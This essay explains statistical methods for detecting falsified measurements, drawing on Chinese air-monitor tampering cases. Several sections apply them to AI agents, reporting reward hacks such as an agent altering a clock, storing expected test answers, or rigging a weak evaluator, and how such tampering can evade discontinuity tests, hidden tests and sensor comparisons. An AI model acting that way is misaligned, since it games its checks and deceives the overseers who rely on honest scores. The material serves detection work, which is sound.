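In practice, a steep hump can look like a jump. If the random part typically moved a reading by only 3 micrograms, the density would fall from its peak at 140 to almost nothing by 150. A test with a bandwidth of 20 micrograms would be too coarse to trace that fall and might report a jump. To avoid this error, the random part must be large compared with the bandwidth. It probably was for Chinese pollution, since Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that weather accounts for 40 percent of the variation in PM10.

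Even honest records can jump at a threshold when people control the outcome exactly. In votes in the US House of Representatives from 1857 to 2004, McCrary found that a measure was 2.6 times as likely to pass by one or two votes as to fail by one or two, with a *t*-statistic of 6.6 for the jump at 50 percent. This can happen without any miscounting, because members vote publicly, so they can trade promises and keep them, and measures tend to come to the floor once a narrow win looks likely. McCrary found no jump in popular elections to the same House, where nobody can coordinate the voters so precisely.

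### Tampering that leaves no jump

A city could falsify every reading and still pass a test for a pile-up at the limit. Ghanem and Zhang give the example of subtracting 50 micrograms from each day's concentration. This shifts the whole distribution left without changing its shape, so a density that was smooth at the limit stays smooth.

Lowering every reading could greatly increase the reward. If PM10 followed a lognormal curve with the average and spread that Ghanem and Zhang report across all cities, subtracting 50 micrograms from each reading would cut the share of days over the limit from about 16 percent to 7 percent. It would also make about a fifth of the readings negative, which would be noticed. Multiplying every reading by three-quarters would remove just as many days over the limit without producing impossible values. Neither method would leave a jump at the limit.

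Officials could subtract a constant from every reading without forecasting anything, so Ghanem and Zhang's argument that they could not foresee the whole period's readings counts only against more elaborate schemes to smooth out the evidence. Residents could see the smog, which is a better reason to doubt that cities did this on a large scale. They would not have noticed a small constant, which is one reason to also compare the readings with outside data, as Ghanem and Zhang did when they matched neighbouring cities on days with the same visibility.

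Tampering can also leave no pile-up if it moves equal numbers of readings across the threshold in each direction. McCrary imagines teachers who decide which pupils attend summer school by marking an exam. They fail some pupils who had just passed but would benefit from summer school, and pass an equal number who had just failed but would not benefit. Many marks are false, yet the counts on each side of the pass mark do not change. Checking for a pile-up therefore works only if nearly all the tampering goes in one direction.

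### When the suspect is an AI agent

The most convenient form of tampering for an AI agent may leave no jump in the distribution at the reward threshold. An agent that alters a clock, as the model in METR's tests did, changes every later reading at once, whereas a city official has to falsify each day's reading separately. If the altered clock runs at three-quarters speed, all recorded running times shrink by a quarter and the distribution stays smooth at the threshold.

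A discontinuity test is best at catching an agent that changes only near misses, but some agents may push their scores well past the threshold. Chinese officials had a reason to stay close to the truth, since reporting a blue-sky day during thick smog would have angered people. An agent whose results nobody can check by eye may have no such reason, and could replace its score with a perfect one, like the hypothetical agent in Wang and colleagues' example. That would leave a spike at 100 percent instead of a jump at the pass mark.

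A jump is also weaker evidence of tampering by an agent than by a city, because an honest agent can produce one by stopping when it succeeds. Suppose an agent may make up to three attempts at a task. Each score comes from the same smooth distribution, and half of all attempts pass. The agent submits its first passing score, or its third score if none passes.

Let *d* be the density of a single attempt's scores at the threshold. The agent submits a score just above the threshold as soon as it gets one. First attempts contribute *d* to the density there, second attempts (which happen half the time) contribute *d*/2, and third attempts (a quarter of the time) contribute *d*/4, for a total of 1.75*d*. The agent submits a score just below the threshold only on the third attempt, so the density there is 0.25*d*. The density is seven times as high on the rewarded side, so θ is ln 7, or 1.95, which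 is positive because the reward now lies above the threshold. This jump is larger in magnitude than the −1.57 for China's model cities, even though every score is accurate.

An investigator can account for repeated attempts by recording them all and testing only the first ones, whose density is smooth in this example. But many agents can measure their own work before they submit it. A programming agent that can run the tests itself will keep fixing its code until they pass, so even its first official score comes after many private attempts. The method therefore works only if the official measurement contains some randomness the agent can't preview.

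Many software tasks fail this condition. Rerunning the same unit tests on the same code usually gives the same result, so no noise spreads honest scores across the threshold. If the agent earns a reward only when all the tests pass, there are also no scores above the threshold to compare with. When the threshold is lower, say 15 tests out of 20, the scores are whole numbers. *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016) reports that conventional statistical tests can perform poorly on whole numbers. The paper offers a test designed for them, but that test assumes that honest counts vary smoothly from one value to the next. Honest counts of passed unit tests may not, because one bug can make ten of them fail together.

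Some physical tasks also allow a pile-up without tampering. An agent that runs a boiler under a limit on average hourly emissions can track the average and turn the boiler down in the last ten minutes of the hour. Its readings would bunch tightly under the limit because it had done its job well. If the agent had to choose the settings a day ahead, changes in the weather and the fuel would scatter the readings, and a sharp jump in their number just under the limit would be much more suspicious.

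The assumption is most plausible when the agent finishes its work first and somebody else then takes a single noisy measurement. For example, an evaluator could draw 400 new questions at random after an agent has submitted a trained model, and require an accuracy of 80 percent. If the model's true accuracy is 80 percent, the random choice of questions will typically move its score by 2 percentage points. Even an agent that knew the true accuracy could not ensure a score of 80.25 instead of 79.75. The assumption can also hold for running times if the evaluator times the program once, on a busy machine that the agent has never used. If the number of such scores jumps at the pass mark, and the evaluator has ruled out rounding, somebody probably changed some of them after the measurement.

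Evaluators have one advantage over environmental regulators because they can collect the equivalent of ten years of daily readings by running an agent 3,650 times. That many readings give the test enough power to detect fairly small jumps. The gain is smaller if the agents share notes or code, because the runs are then not independent.

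## What does a second sensor reveal?

A second sensor can reveal tampering that leaves no pile-up at the reward threshold, as long as the suspect cannot reach that sensor. A gap between the two sensors' readings is weak evidence by itself, because instruments often disagree for reasons other than tampering. It is much stronger evidence if the gap widens when the suspect stands to gain from tampering. For AI agents, the second sensor is usually a set of hidden tests or a stricter evaluator, and the main difficulty is keeping it out of the agent's reach.

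### Why the gap should widen

Suppose a city's official monitor and an independent sensor measure the same air. The gap is the independent reading minus the official one. Without tampering, the gap comes from a lasting difference in calibration between the two instruments and from noise that varies from day to day. Tampering that lowers the official reading increases the gap, and should do so mainly on days when a lower reading brings a reward.

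Take 100 days when pollution was near the reward threshold, with an average gap of 8 units, and 100 other days with an average gap of 2. On both kinds of day, the gap has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) of 15 units. The averages differ by 6 units, and the standard error of that difference is

√(15²/100 + 15²/100) ≈ 2.1

The difference is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 0.2 percent of the time. A constant calibration error can't explain it. If the official monitor always reads 2 units low, the error adds 2 to both averages and cancels when we subtract one from the other.

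A calibration error that grows with pollution does not cancel out when an investigator compares days with different pollution levels. If the official monitor reads 6 percent low, it is 9 units too low on a day with a true level of 150 and 3 units too low on a day with a true level of 50, so the gaps differ by 6 units even without tampering. The investigator can guard against this by choosing comparison days from both sides of the threshold so that the two groups have the same average pollution.

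The subtraction also removes constant tampering. If an official takes 5 units off every reading, the data look the same as data from a badly set monitor, and only someone who visits the station with a reference instrument can tell the two apart. Small amounts of selective tampering are also hard to detect. With 100 days in each group, the usual 5 percent test would catch a true widening of 6 units 88 percent of the time, but a widening of 3 units only 41 percent of the time. Catching a widening of 2 units 80 percent of the time would take about 700 days in each group.

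### US monitors in five Chinese cities

The US embassy in Beijing and consulates in four other Chinese cities ran air monitors that local officials did not control. *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (Turiel and Kaufmann, 2021) compared these monitors' hourly readings of PM2.5, particles up to 2.5 micrometres across, with those from official stations from January 2015 to June 2017.

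By then, the government had abolished the blue-sky-day target and was judging cities on how much they cut average particulate pollution, so a city could no longer gain much by moving a reading just past a threshold. Because stations sent their readings straight to the central ministry, officials who wanted to falsify one had to interfere with the sensor or the air around it.

Turiel and Kaufmann combined each city's eight to twelve official stations into one average. Nearby stations counted more, so one 2 kilometres from the US monitor had five times the weight of one 10 kilometres away. They then fitted a line that predicts the US reading from the official average:

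US reading = 4.4 + 1.016 × official average

The US readings were slightly higher overall. Turiel and Kaufmann did not treat this as evidence of tampering, because the US monitors were in city centres, where the air tends to be dirtier, and the official stations were more spread out.

They looked instead for individual hours that departed sharply from the line, using a technique called impulse indicator saturation. It gives every hour its own adjustment, then drops those small enough to be noise. With the cut-off they chose, about one hour in 100 should keep its adjustment by chance. Those hours should split evenly between unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low US readings.

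| City | Divergent hours expected | Divergent hours found | Share with US reading unexpectedly high |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beijing | 208 | 310 | 63.5% |
| Shenyang | 201 | 293 | 78.8% |
| Shanghai | 196 | 189 | 48.7% |
| Guangzhou | 203 | 273 | 67.8% |
| Chengdu | 204 | 325 | 73.2% |
| All five | 1,012 | 1,390 | 67.8% |

The excess was all in one direction. The US reading was unusually high in about 940 hours, compared with 506 expected, and unusually low in about 450, slightly fewer than expected. If the noise simply had more extreme values than the method assumes, both counts should have been higher than expected.

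If tampering caused the excess, it was rare but severe. The extra 378 hours are only 0.4 percent of the 101,245 hours in the study, but in the most polluted of the divergent hours, official readings were 18 percent (Shanghai) to 41 percent (Guangzhou) lower than US ones. A comparison of averages could easily miss such tampering. *Numerical simulations of the effects of regional topography on haze pollution* found that in November and December 2015, the average of eight official Beijing stations correlated at 0.96 with the embassy monitor, and their means differed by only 0.81 micrograms per cubic metre. Understating the readings for 12 hours by 100 micrograms per cubic metre would shift a two-month average by about 0.8.

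Distance is a serious alternative explanation. The US embassy's monitor was a single instrument, while the official figure was an average over several kilometres. Smoke from a nearby road or building site could sharply raise the single monitor's reading and barely move the average, which would produce the lopsided pattern in the table. The embassy also used a different device and method from the official stations, according to *Comparison of Hourly PM2.5 Observations Between Urban and Suburban Areas in Beijing*, and two methods may diverge more in heavy smog.

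Turiel and Kaufmann ran a placebo test in Taiwan, where they had no reason to suspect tampering. They compared five pairs of neighbouring stations, on average 4.3 kilometres apart, and no pair had significantly more divergent hours than chance would produce. This suggests that the method doesn't raise false alarms from ordinary local weather. However, each comparison was between two individual stations run by the same government, so the test couldn't show whether the method would also avoid false alarms when comparing a single monitor with an average, or with a different kind of instrument.

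Turiel and Kaufmann also tested the method on two cases where tampering had definitely occurred. In September and October 2017, officials in Xinyu and Xinyang hired people to stuff cotton yarn into the sensors of one station in each city and spray them with mist. The method compared each station with its neighbours and found 106 divergences in Xinyu, where chance would produce 71, and 93 in Xinyang, where chance would produce 57. It also flagged seven of the 20 earlier two-month periods, but none of the 14 later ones. Turiel and Kaufmann conclude that the tampering began well before the officials were caught. That is plausible, since false alarms caused by faulty equipment or odd weather should have continued afterwards. However, the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest, because the count for Xinyu includes 7,110 hourly observations from a period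 of only 1,464 hours, so each hour probably appears several times.

A further finding is weaker evidence of tampering than it looks. US readings were more likely to be unexpectedly high in hours when they were high overall, which Turiel and Kaufmann take as a sign that officials were hiding the worst pollution. But anything that raises the US reading, including noise, makes it both high and unexpectedly high, so this pattern would appear even without tampering. Shanghai shows the same pattern, even though it had no excess of divergent hours. An investigator could avoid this problem by identifying the high-pollution hours with a third source, such as a weather forecast, that doesn't share the US monitor's noise.

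### Matching cities by visibility

Most Chinese cities had no US monitor, and the embassy in Beijing did not measure the pollutants that counted towards blue-sky days. Ghanem and Zhang therefore used visibility, the distance at which an observer can just see a dark object against the sky. Particles in the air absorb and scatter light, so visibility falls as pollution rises. The readings came from weather stations, whose staff gained nothing by making the air seem cleaner.

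Ghanem and Zhang paired cities that were each other's nearest neighbour and in the same province, which left 13 usable pairs. Within each pair, they compared days with similar visibility, wind, temperature and rainfall, even if the dates differed. If both cities reported honestly, their pollution indexes on such days should have had the same distribution.

To check this, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value of the index, the test compares the share of days at or below that value in each city, then finds the largest difference. If 70 percent of one city's days had an index of 100 or less, compared with 50 percent of the other's, the largest difference would be at least 20 percentage points. They also compared the two cities' average indexes and adjusted for the large number of weather combinations they tested.

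Nine of the 13 pairs had at least one significant difference. Except in Xi'an and neighbouring Xianyang, most of the differences occurred on days with high visibility and little wind. Ghanem and Zhang suggest that residents could not easily contradict a false report on a clear day, and that a city had more need to falsify its reports to reach its target when there was little wind to disperse the pollution. In one set of weather conditions, Xi'an reported almost no days with an index between 100 and 125, which fits the gap Andrews had noticed above the limit.

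Visibility is also least useful as a measure of pollution on clear days. Observers recorded it only up to 7 or 10 miles, so two cities with honest pollution data could both report the maximum visibility while one had noticeably dirtier air. Some of the differences on clear days may therefore reflect poor matching. Local geography could have a similar effect, for example if a sea breeze cleaned the air in one city more than in the other.

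The matching test can't identify which city in a pair falsified its readings, and it can't detect falsification if both cities did it in the same way. The discontinuity test had flagged one of the cities in three of the four pairs where the matching test found no significant difference. Passing the matching test was therefore poor evidence of honesty, perhaps because there were too few comparable days.

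One study points to fairly clear days before 2011, and the other to very smoggy hours after 2014. The change in incentives could explain the difference. Under the blue-sky target, lowering a reading helped only if the true value was slightly over the limit. Once the target was an annual average, a large reduction in a very high reading helped more than a small reduction in a moderate one. An investigator has to know how the reward works to predict where the gap between the sensors should widen.

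### When neighbouring stations disagree

Regulators can make such comparisons automatically every hour. The Institute of Atmospheric Physics' *How to Quickly Identify Outliers in Air Quality Monitoring Data* (2018) describes a program that checks readings from 1,436 Chinese stations within a minute. The program predicts each reading twice, once from other stations' readings and once from the same station's readings at other times. It then calculates how unlikely the two prediction errors are together and flags the reading if the combination is improbable enough.

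The stations generate about 34,500 hourly readings a day, so a rule that flags one valid reading in a thousand would raise about 34 false alarms daily. The program is designed to remove faulty data, which suits a pollution forecast, but anyone looking for tampering should keep the flagged readings because they may be evidence of it.

China's national monitoring centre has people follow up such leads. *Watchdog strengthens monitoring protection* (Hou, 2020) reports that one team compares stations within the same city and consults satellite data. Staff also take their own samples at each station on five days a year, using three devices whose readings must match before the centre accepts the result. This is a good check on calibration, but it would miss an official who tampers only on other days. The head of the centre told Hou that no falsification could escape detection, but nobody can know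 that because undetected cases are never counted.

A disagreement between sensors is most useful as a reason to inspect. Sixth Tone's *Xian Air Quality Station Accused of Tampering With Sensors* reports that central authorities noticed abnormally low readings from a station in Xi'an in 2016 and sent an inspector. The low readings alone could have come from a broken pump, but someone had allegedly blocked the sampling device with cotton wool, and someone erased the station's security videos before the inspector arrived.

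Researchers outside government are working on similar tools. In a public challenge called *Anomaly detection*, the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA) offers hourly readings from India, China, Germany and the United States for 2021 to 2023. It invites people to write algorithms that find stations with suspicious records, such as those that read lower than their neighbours only when pollution is high. CREA wants to rank stations so that agencies know which to inspect first, and it warns that a suspicious record may be due to poor calibration.

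Two disputes in India in November 2026 show how hard it can be to interpret a discrepancy. During severe smog in Delhi, the air-quality analyst Kumar pointed out that four stations had recorded PM2.5 below 30 micrograms while others were close to 1,000, the monitors' upper limit. Another 227 hourly readings were missing. EconoTimes' *India Pollution Board Says System Excludes Above-Range Air Readings* (2026) reports that the official system leaves out readings above the monitors' range, which is an innocent reason for gaps of this kind. The omissions still make the average too low, and they don't explain the four very low readings.

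The other dispute was in Kerala, where a mobile platform showed an air quality index above 300 for the state capital and the official monitors did not. Mohan (2026) reports in *Conflicting AQI readings prompts Keralam to plan reliable system* that the state government appointed an expert committee. The conflict shows that at least one of the readings was wrong, but not which one.

### Hidden tests and stricter evaluators

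When an AI agent writes software, the tests it can see are like the official monitor, and hidden tests can serve as the second sensor. An agent that stores the expected answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues held back 30 percent of the tests for each programming problem, up to ten.

Three commercial coding agents submitted 14 programs that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were reward hacks and three relied on shortcuts that did not solve the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or overlooked an unusual case. Each of these four failed only one hidden test, so the number of failures may help separate honest mistakes from cheating.

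About half of the hacks that Gabor and colleagues confirmed did not show this pattern. Some agents cheated so clumsily that they failed the visible tests as well, and others passed both sets. By contrast, when GPT-5 read the submitted code for clearly specified problems, it caught every known hack and wrongly flagged one honest program, so the hidden tests added little to the AI judge. But the comparison of judges included only 12 hacks, and short contest problems are probably easier to judge than large software projects, where hidden tests might add more. Even on contest problems, Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as a cheap first filter so that developers pay for a judge less often.

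Hidden tests can share the weaknesses of the visible ones. In three cases, a program with a shortcut passed both sets because the benchmark had too few tests of the kind that would have exposed the shortcut. Ten tests are also too few to reliably catch occasional errors. A program that gives wrong answers on 5 percent of inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests about 60 percent of the time.

A stricter evaluator protects against a different kind of cheating, in which the agent interferes with the testing process. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained coding models with a deliberately weak evaluator. It loaded the model's files into the same program that ran the tests, so a submission could change how the results were reported. Their strict evaluator ran the solution in a separate process and compared the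 answers itself.

Hu and colleagues count a submission as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of three known cheating mechanisms, passes the weak evaluator and fails the strict one. They require both the mechanism and the disagreement between evaluators because a program containing a mechanism might never run it or might be correct anyway, and the strict evaluator may reject a program for an unrelated reason. The combined rule produces very few false alarms. The researchers inspected 400 confirmed hacks by hand and agreed with every label. If even 1 percent of such labels were wrong, a random sample of 400 would contain no errors only about 2 percent of the time.

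That inspection does not show how many hacks the rule misses, and it certainly misses some. The strict evaluator used the same test questions as the weak one, so a program that had stored the answers could pass both. In one experiment, stored answers accounted for most of the strict passes by two of the models. Hidden tests would catch stored answers but could miss interference if the weak evaluator ran them. Protection against both requires new questions and a separate process.

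Developers can also watch for a widening gap between two evaluators' pass rates without identifying any particular hack. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues rewarded models for passing the weak evaluator. The models' pass rate on it rose, while their pass rate on the strict evaluator stayed near zero. The strict evaluator could reveal this gap because it never supplied the reward. If it had, training would have favoured any way around it that the models found, and it would no longer have been an independent sensor.

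### When agreement proves nothing

Agreement between two sensors is evidence of honesty only if a tampering agent would have had trouble producing it. Suppose the sensors agree 95 percent of the time when an agent works honestly. If a tampering agent can alter the second sensor to match the first in only 10 percent of cases, and the sensors otherwise disagree, agreement is 9.5 times as likely from an honest agent as from a tampering one. If the tampering agent can always make both sensors match, agreement is no more likely from an honest agent.

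Adding sensors doesn't help if the same party can reach them all. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* (2018) reports that people in Linfen tampered with six automatic stations more than 100 times in about a year. If they had lowered all six readings together, comparing the stations would not have revealed the tampering. A satellite would have been much harder for them to reach. Similarly, the vault program in Roger and colleagues' benchmark faked all three measurements. Researchers have tried to detect this kind of tampering by training detectors on cases where the measurements disagree and applying them to cases where they all agree.

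An agent can also influence a second sensor without altering it, if that sensor has access to the first one's false reading. When Hu and colleagues asked other AI models to review submissions, most of the reviewers accepted more hacks when they could see that the weak evaluator had passed the work. Reviewers should therefore reach a verdict before they see the evaluator's score.

Even with read-only access to the second sensor, an agent can defeat the comparison by keeping each falsified reading close enough to the second sensor's for the difference to pass as noise. An evaluator can prevent this by running the second check on a separate machine after the agent has finished, and by withholding the results from any agent that will face the same check again.

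## What can satellites show that sensors on the ground cannot?

A satellite can show whether the air over a whole area got cleaner when ground stations reported that it did. It measures pollution far less precisely than a ground sensor, but local officials cannot reach it to tamper with it, and most of its errors average out over many readings. Its main weakness is that it can miss a real improvement close to a station. A fall in pollution that appears only in the ground readings is therefore suspicious, but it may be real.

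### From blocked sunlight to particles at ground level

Instruments such as MODIS, which NASA launched on two satellites, measure aerosol optical depth (AOD), or how much sunlight the particles in a column of air block. With the sun directly overhead, the share of direct sunlight that gets past the particles is

e^(−AOD)

At an aerosol optical depth (AOD) of 0.5, 61 percent of the sunlight coming straight down gets through the aerosols without being scattered or absorbed, and at an AOD of 1, 37 percent does. Scientists infer AOD from the light that the air and the ground reflect into space.

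The column runs from the ground to the top of the atmosphere, whereas a monitoring station samples only the air around its inlet. Suppose the concentration at the station is the same on two days, but the pollution extends 500 metres up on the first day and 1,500 metres up on the second. AOD will be three times as high on the second day, because three times as many particles are overhead. Humidity also raises AOD, since many particles swell as they absorb water. Scientists therefore estimate ground-level PM2.5 by combining AOD with a model of the weather and atmospheric chemistry.

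Scientists usually calibrate the satellite-based estimates against ground stations as well. According to an article in Resources, a magazine on environmental economics, estimates calibrated for the whole world were too high where US stations recorded heavy pollution, and calibrating with North American stations alone largely fixed this. But calibration can make the estimates useless for detecting tampering. If officials lowered every reading in a region by 10 percent and scientists recalibrated to those readings, the estimates would also fall by 10 percent and the discrepancy would disappear.

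AOD is unavailable under cloud or at night, and each satellite passes over only about once a day, at roughly the same time. AOD therefore could not reveal tampering by an official who acted only after dark. But because satellite schedules don't depend on the ground monitors, satellites are useful for checking what happens when those monitors are off or when a government automates them.

### Why a noisy instrument can be good enough

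Suppose officials start taking 10 micrograms per cubic metre off every PM2.5 reading. The gap between the satellite estimate and the official reading normally varies by about 40 micrograms from day to day, so nobody could spot the change on a single day. With 400 days before the change and 400 after it, the standard error of the difference in the average gap is

√(40²/400 + 40²/400) ≈ 2.8 micrograms

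The average gap should widen by 10 micrograms. That is 3.5 standard errors, or somewhat fewer in practice, because one spell of weather can distort a week of satellite estimates. A more precise satellite would need fewer days to detect the change, but an instrument that the officials could adjust to match their own would be useless however long it ran.

This comparison can catch an official who subtracts a constant amount, which a comparison of high-stakes and low-stakes days cannot. But the investigator needs to know roughly when the tampering began, and averaging removes only errors unrelated to that date. If the officials started in autumn, as the polluted layer of air became shallower, the relationship between AOD and PM2.5 would change at the same time. Comparing the city with others that had the same weather but no new reason to tamper can correct for this.

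### Cotton yarn and water cannons

On the evening of 5 March 2016, the PM10 reading at a station in the Chang'an district of Xi'an fell by 41 percent in three hours, from 361 to 213 micrograms per cubic metre. Over the same three hours, the average at nearby stations rose from 316 to 361. InforMEA's *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the court judgment, attributes the fall to cotton yarn that officials had stuffed into the sampling equipment, which disrupted the flow of air through it.

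The next afternoon the reading jumped from 188 to 426 in an hour, while the other stations barely changed. Somebody had probably taken the yarn out. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that officials in Xi'an sometimes removed the stuffing when readings fell too low and put it back when pollution rose.

Caixin's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five officials in late October 2016. The court later sentenced them to 15 to 22 months in prison. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) describes a similar case in another district of Xi'an, where a blocked station recorded about 15 micrograms of PM2.5 while others in the district recorded more than four times as much.

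Spraying water has a similar effect, except that it cleans a little of the air. Suppose a water cannon halves the concentration of particles within 100 metres of a station. That area is one ten-thousandth of a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres, so the average over the circle falls by only 0.005 percent. AOD would change even less, because the spray reaches only the bottom of the column. A citywide traffic ban that halved pollution at the station would also lower it over many square kilometres, which a satellite could detect.

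Unlike stuffing a sensor with yarn, spraying water near one can be innocent, because cities also spray roads and building sites to control dust. In 2025 critics accused Delhi's government of spraying water around monitoring stations and switching some off when pollution was high, according to The Star's *India’s capital accused of tampering with air quality readings* (2025). The Tribune's *Delhi’s AQI row* reports that officials denied the charge and called the spraying routine dust control. Satellites may not settle such a dispute, since the effect of ordinary dust control might be too small to detect from space. The trucks' routes would be better evidence. In Shaoyang, in Hunan province, two trucks meant to control dust throughout the city concentrated on the area near two monitoring stations during smog, according to Caixin's *What Bad Air Hunan Officials Use Mist Cannons to Fool Pollution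 Meters* (2018).

### When cities hired the firms that ran their monitors

In 2016 China's central government took the national monitoring stations away from city governments and gave each city's stations to one of six private firms. It paid the firms itself, so that cities would have no influence over them. But a city could still hire its assigned firm for other work, such as monitoring in its industrial zones. Fisman and colleagues investigated whether cities used these contracts to obtain lower readings.

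The reform raised the chance of a contract with the assigned firm in a given quarter by 16.6 percentage points, compared with a base rate of 12.5 percent, among pairs of cities and firms that did business at some point from 2015 to 2018. With pairs that never did business included, the increase was 1.2 points, compared with a base rate of 0.9 percent. The increase was larger in cities whose top official was still young enough to be promoted.

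The researchers then looked at what happened to the readings after a city first hired its own operator. They used about 1.5 million daily readings from 2016 to 2018 and a regression that, in simplified form, is

log(reading) = *β* × signed + station + day + weather + other adjustments

"Signed" is 1 from the month of a city's first contract and 0 before it or in cities that never signed. The station term removes lasting differences between stations, and the day term removes anything that affected the whole country that day. The other adjustments allow for changes from quarter to quarter in each province and operating firm, and for a steady trend in each city. *β* then measures how much more the readings changed in cities that signed than in those that had not, a comparison economists call difference-in-differences.

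They ran the same regression on a satellite-based estimate of PM2.5 within 10 kilometres of each station.

| Measure (in logs) | Change after the contract | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported PM2.5 | −0.056 | 0.018 |
| Reported PM10 | −0.042 | 0.017 |
| Reported air quality index | −0.033 | 0.014 |
| Satellite-based PM2.5 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Reported minus satellite-based PM2.5 | −0.056 | 0.021 |

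A log change of −0.056 is a 5.4 percent fall, or about 3 micrograms per cubic metre at the average level in the cities that signed. Residents would not notice a discrepancy this small by looking at the sky.

An event study shows when the change happened. It replaces *β* with a separate estimate for each month, from nine months before the contract to nine months after. The reported and satellite-based figures moved together until the contract. Then the reported figure fell and remained lower, while the satellite-based one stayed flat.

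Readings from the months before the contract help rule out other explanations. If cities had been rewarding firms that were already lowering the readings, the fall should have begun before the contract. If firms had kept readings high to pressure cities into hiring them, the readings should have risen beforehand. Fisman and colleagues found neither pattern.

A city that buys monitoring services might also be starting a wider campaign against pollution. To allow for this, the researchers compared cities that hired their own operator with cities that hired one of the other five firms in the same month. The fall in reported PM2.5 was larger in this comparison, at −0.082 (standard error 0.030), and the satellite-based estimate again barely changed. Cities may have hired their operators because they had got to know them or wanted equipment that matched the national stations, but neither reason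 would explain why the readings fell.

Other checks gave weaker support. Because cities signed at different times, an ordinary regression can mislead by comparing cities that sign later with cities that have already signed. Fisman and colleagues tried three methods that avoid this problem; two gave similar results, and the third gave a smaller and less precise estimate of the fall. When they used only data from 2017 and 2018, after nearly all the stations had changed hands, the fall in PM2.5 was larger but the fall in PM10 was no longer statistically significant.

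The effect also shrank in wet weather. When rainfall was one standard deviation above a city's average, reported PM2.5 fell by about 3.4 percent instead of 5.4 percent. Spraying water near the sensors would produce this pattern, because rain would already have removed some of the particles. But washing the city's streets would produce it too, so the result does not show that the reported drop was false.

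### Would the satellite have recorded a real improvement?

Yang (2026), in *Discussion of Strategic Capture of Monitors*, doubts that the satellite data are detailed enough to tell a false reading from a local clean-up. If a city moved polluting businesses from the streets around a station to a district 5 kilometres away, the station would correctly record cleaner air, but the satellite average over a 10-kilometre circle would not change. The data would look the same if officials had blocked the sensor.

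The main satellite series is even coarser than the 10-kilometre circle suggests. It comes from a NASA reanalysis, which feeds satellite observations into a model of the atmosphere and uses it to fill in cloudy days and nights. The original grid cells are more than 50 kilometres across. Fisman and colleagues interpolated the values to a finer grid, but this cannot add detail missing from the original data. They also checked raw AOD from a 1-kilometre grid, averaged within 5 and 10 kilometres of each station, and found no fall after the contracts. That is better evidence, although a clean-up confined to a few streets could still be too small to show in the average.

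Cities clean up selectively around pollution monitors. In *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found from remote-sensing data that pollution next to automated monitors fell by 3.2 percent compared with areas farther away. That difference could account for more than half of the 5.4 percent fall in reported PM2.5.

Yang also points out that errors in the satellite data could hide real changes. If the satellite-based estimate moved one for one with pollution at the stations, a real change of −0.056 would be about 3.6 standard errors from the change it recorded. But it probably moves much less. After the researchers remove lasting differences between stations and nationwide changes from day to day, a satellite-based estimate that is 10 percent higher goes with a ground reading that is only about 3 percent higher. The two series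 have a similar proportional spread, so a ground reading that is 10 percent higher probably also goes with a satellite-based estimate that is only about 3 percent higher. A real change of −0.056 on the ground might then change the satellite-based estimate by only −0.017, about one standard error, which would be easy to miss.

A monthly satellite dataset that tracks the ground readings much more closely addresses part of this objection. It changed by only −0.009 (standard error 0.011) after the contracts, and a real citywide fall of 5 percent should have been visible in it. Scientists calibrate this dataset to ground stations, which would tend to pull it towards any falsified readings, so the calibration can't explain why it didn't fall with them. A citywide improvement is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a clean-up near the stations remains possible.

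Data on penalties are some evidence against a local clean-up. After a contract, the chance that a factory within 15 kilometres of a station received a penalty for air pollution in a given quarter fell by about 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 2.9 percent. Factories 30 to 45 kilometres away became more likely to receive one. A city trying to clean the air around its stations would probably not have penalised nearby factories less often, although it could have diverted traffic instead. Yang asks why the satellite data do not show pollution rising near the stations if enforcement there weakened. The increase may have been too small to detect.

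Yang suggests looking for more direct signs of tampering, such as missing data, reports of malfunctions and sudden drops at night. Investigators might find abrupt changes like those at the Xi'an station. It would also help to know whether larger contracts led to larger falls. The current evidence comes from only 34 cities that hired their operator.

Yang also questions whether a firm would risk its valuable national contract for a small local one. However, staff from at least one firm did take part in tampering. The 16 people detained over the blocked and sprayed monitors in Linfen included employees of the private operator. Yang puts the false reduction there at 30 to 50 percent.

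Fisman and colleagues also estimate that collusion cancelled 65 to 130 percent of the reform's benefit in affected cities. This estimate is much less certain than their main result. Among the more polluted half of cities, satellite-based PM2.5 fell by 0.56 micrograms less from late 2015 to late 2018 in those that had hired their operator. The researchers compare this with a benefit of 0.42 to 0.86 micrograms, but that range comes from another study and measures the effect of real-time monitoring, not of the change of operators.

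### Power plants with an easier and a harder target

The best way to find out whether a satellite would have recorded an improvement is to look at a place where a similar improvement was probably real. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) includes such a comparison. In July 2014 China lowered its limit on sulphur dioxide in the exhaust of existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in "key regions" with heavy pollution and large populations.

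Karplus and colleagues compared readings from automatic monitors in coal plants' chimneys with satellite measurements of sulphur dioxide within 35 kilometres of each plant. They used only plants with at least half of the coal-power capacity in that area, so that emissions from other plants would not obscure their own. Sulphur dioxide suits this method better than PM2.5 because it comes straight from the chimney and doesn't last long in the air. Much PM2.5 forms in the atmosphere from other pollutants, sometimes far from their source.

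| Region | New limit (mg/m³) | Log change in reported SO2 (standard error) | Log change in satellite SO2 (standard error) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other regions | 200 | −0.325 (0.070) | −0.208 (0.074) |
| Key regions | 50 | −0.509 (0.239) | 0.004 (0.100) |

Where the target was easier, the satellite recorded about 64 percent of the reported change. When the researchers kept only plants with at least 70 percent of the local capacity, the satellite and reported changes were almost equal, which suggests that emissions from neighbouring plants had diluted the signal. The satellite could clearly detect a real cut of this size.

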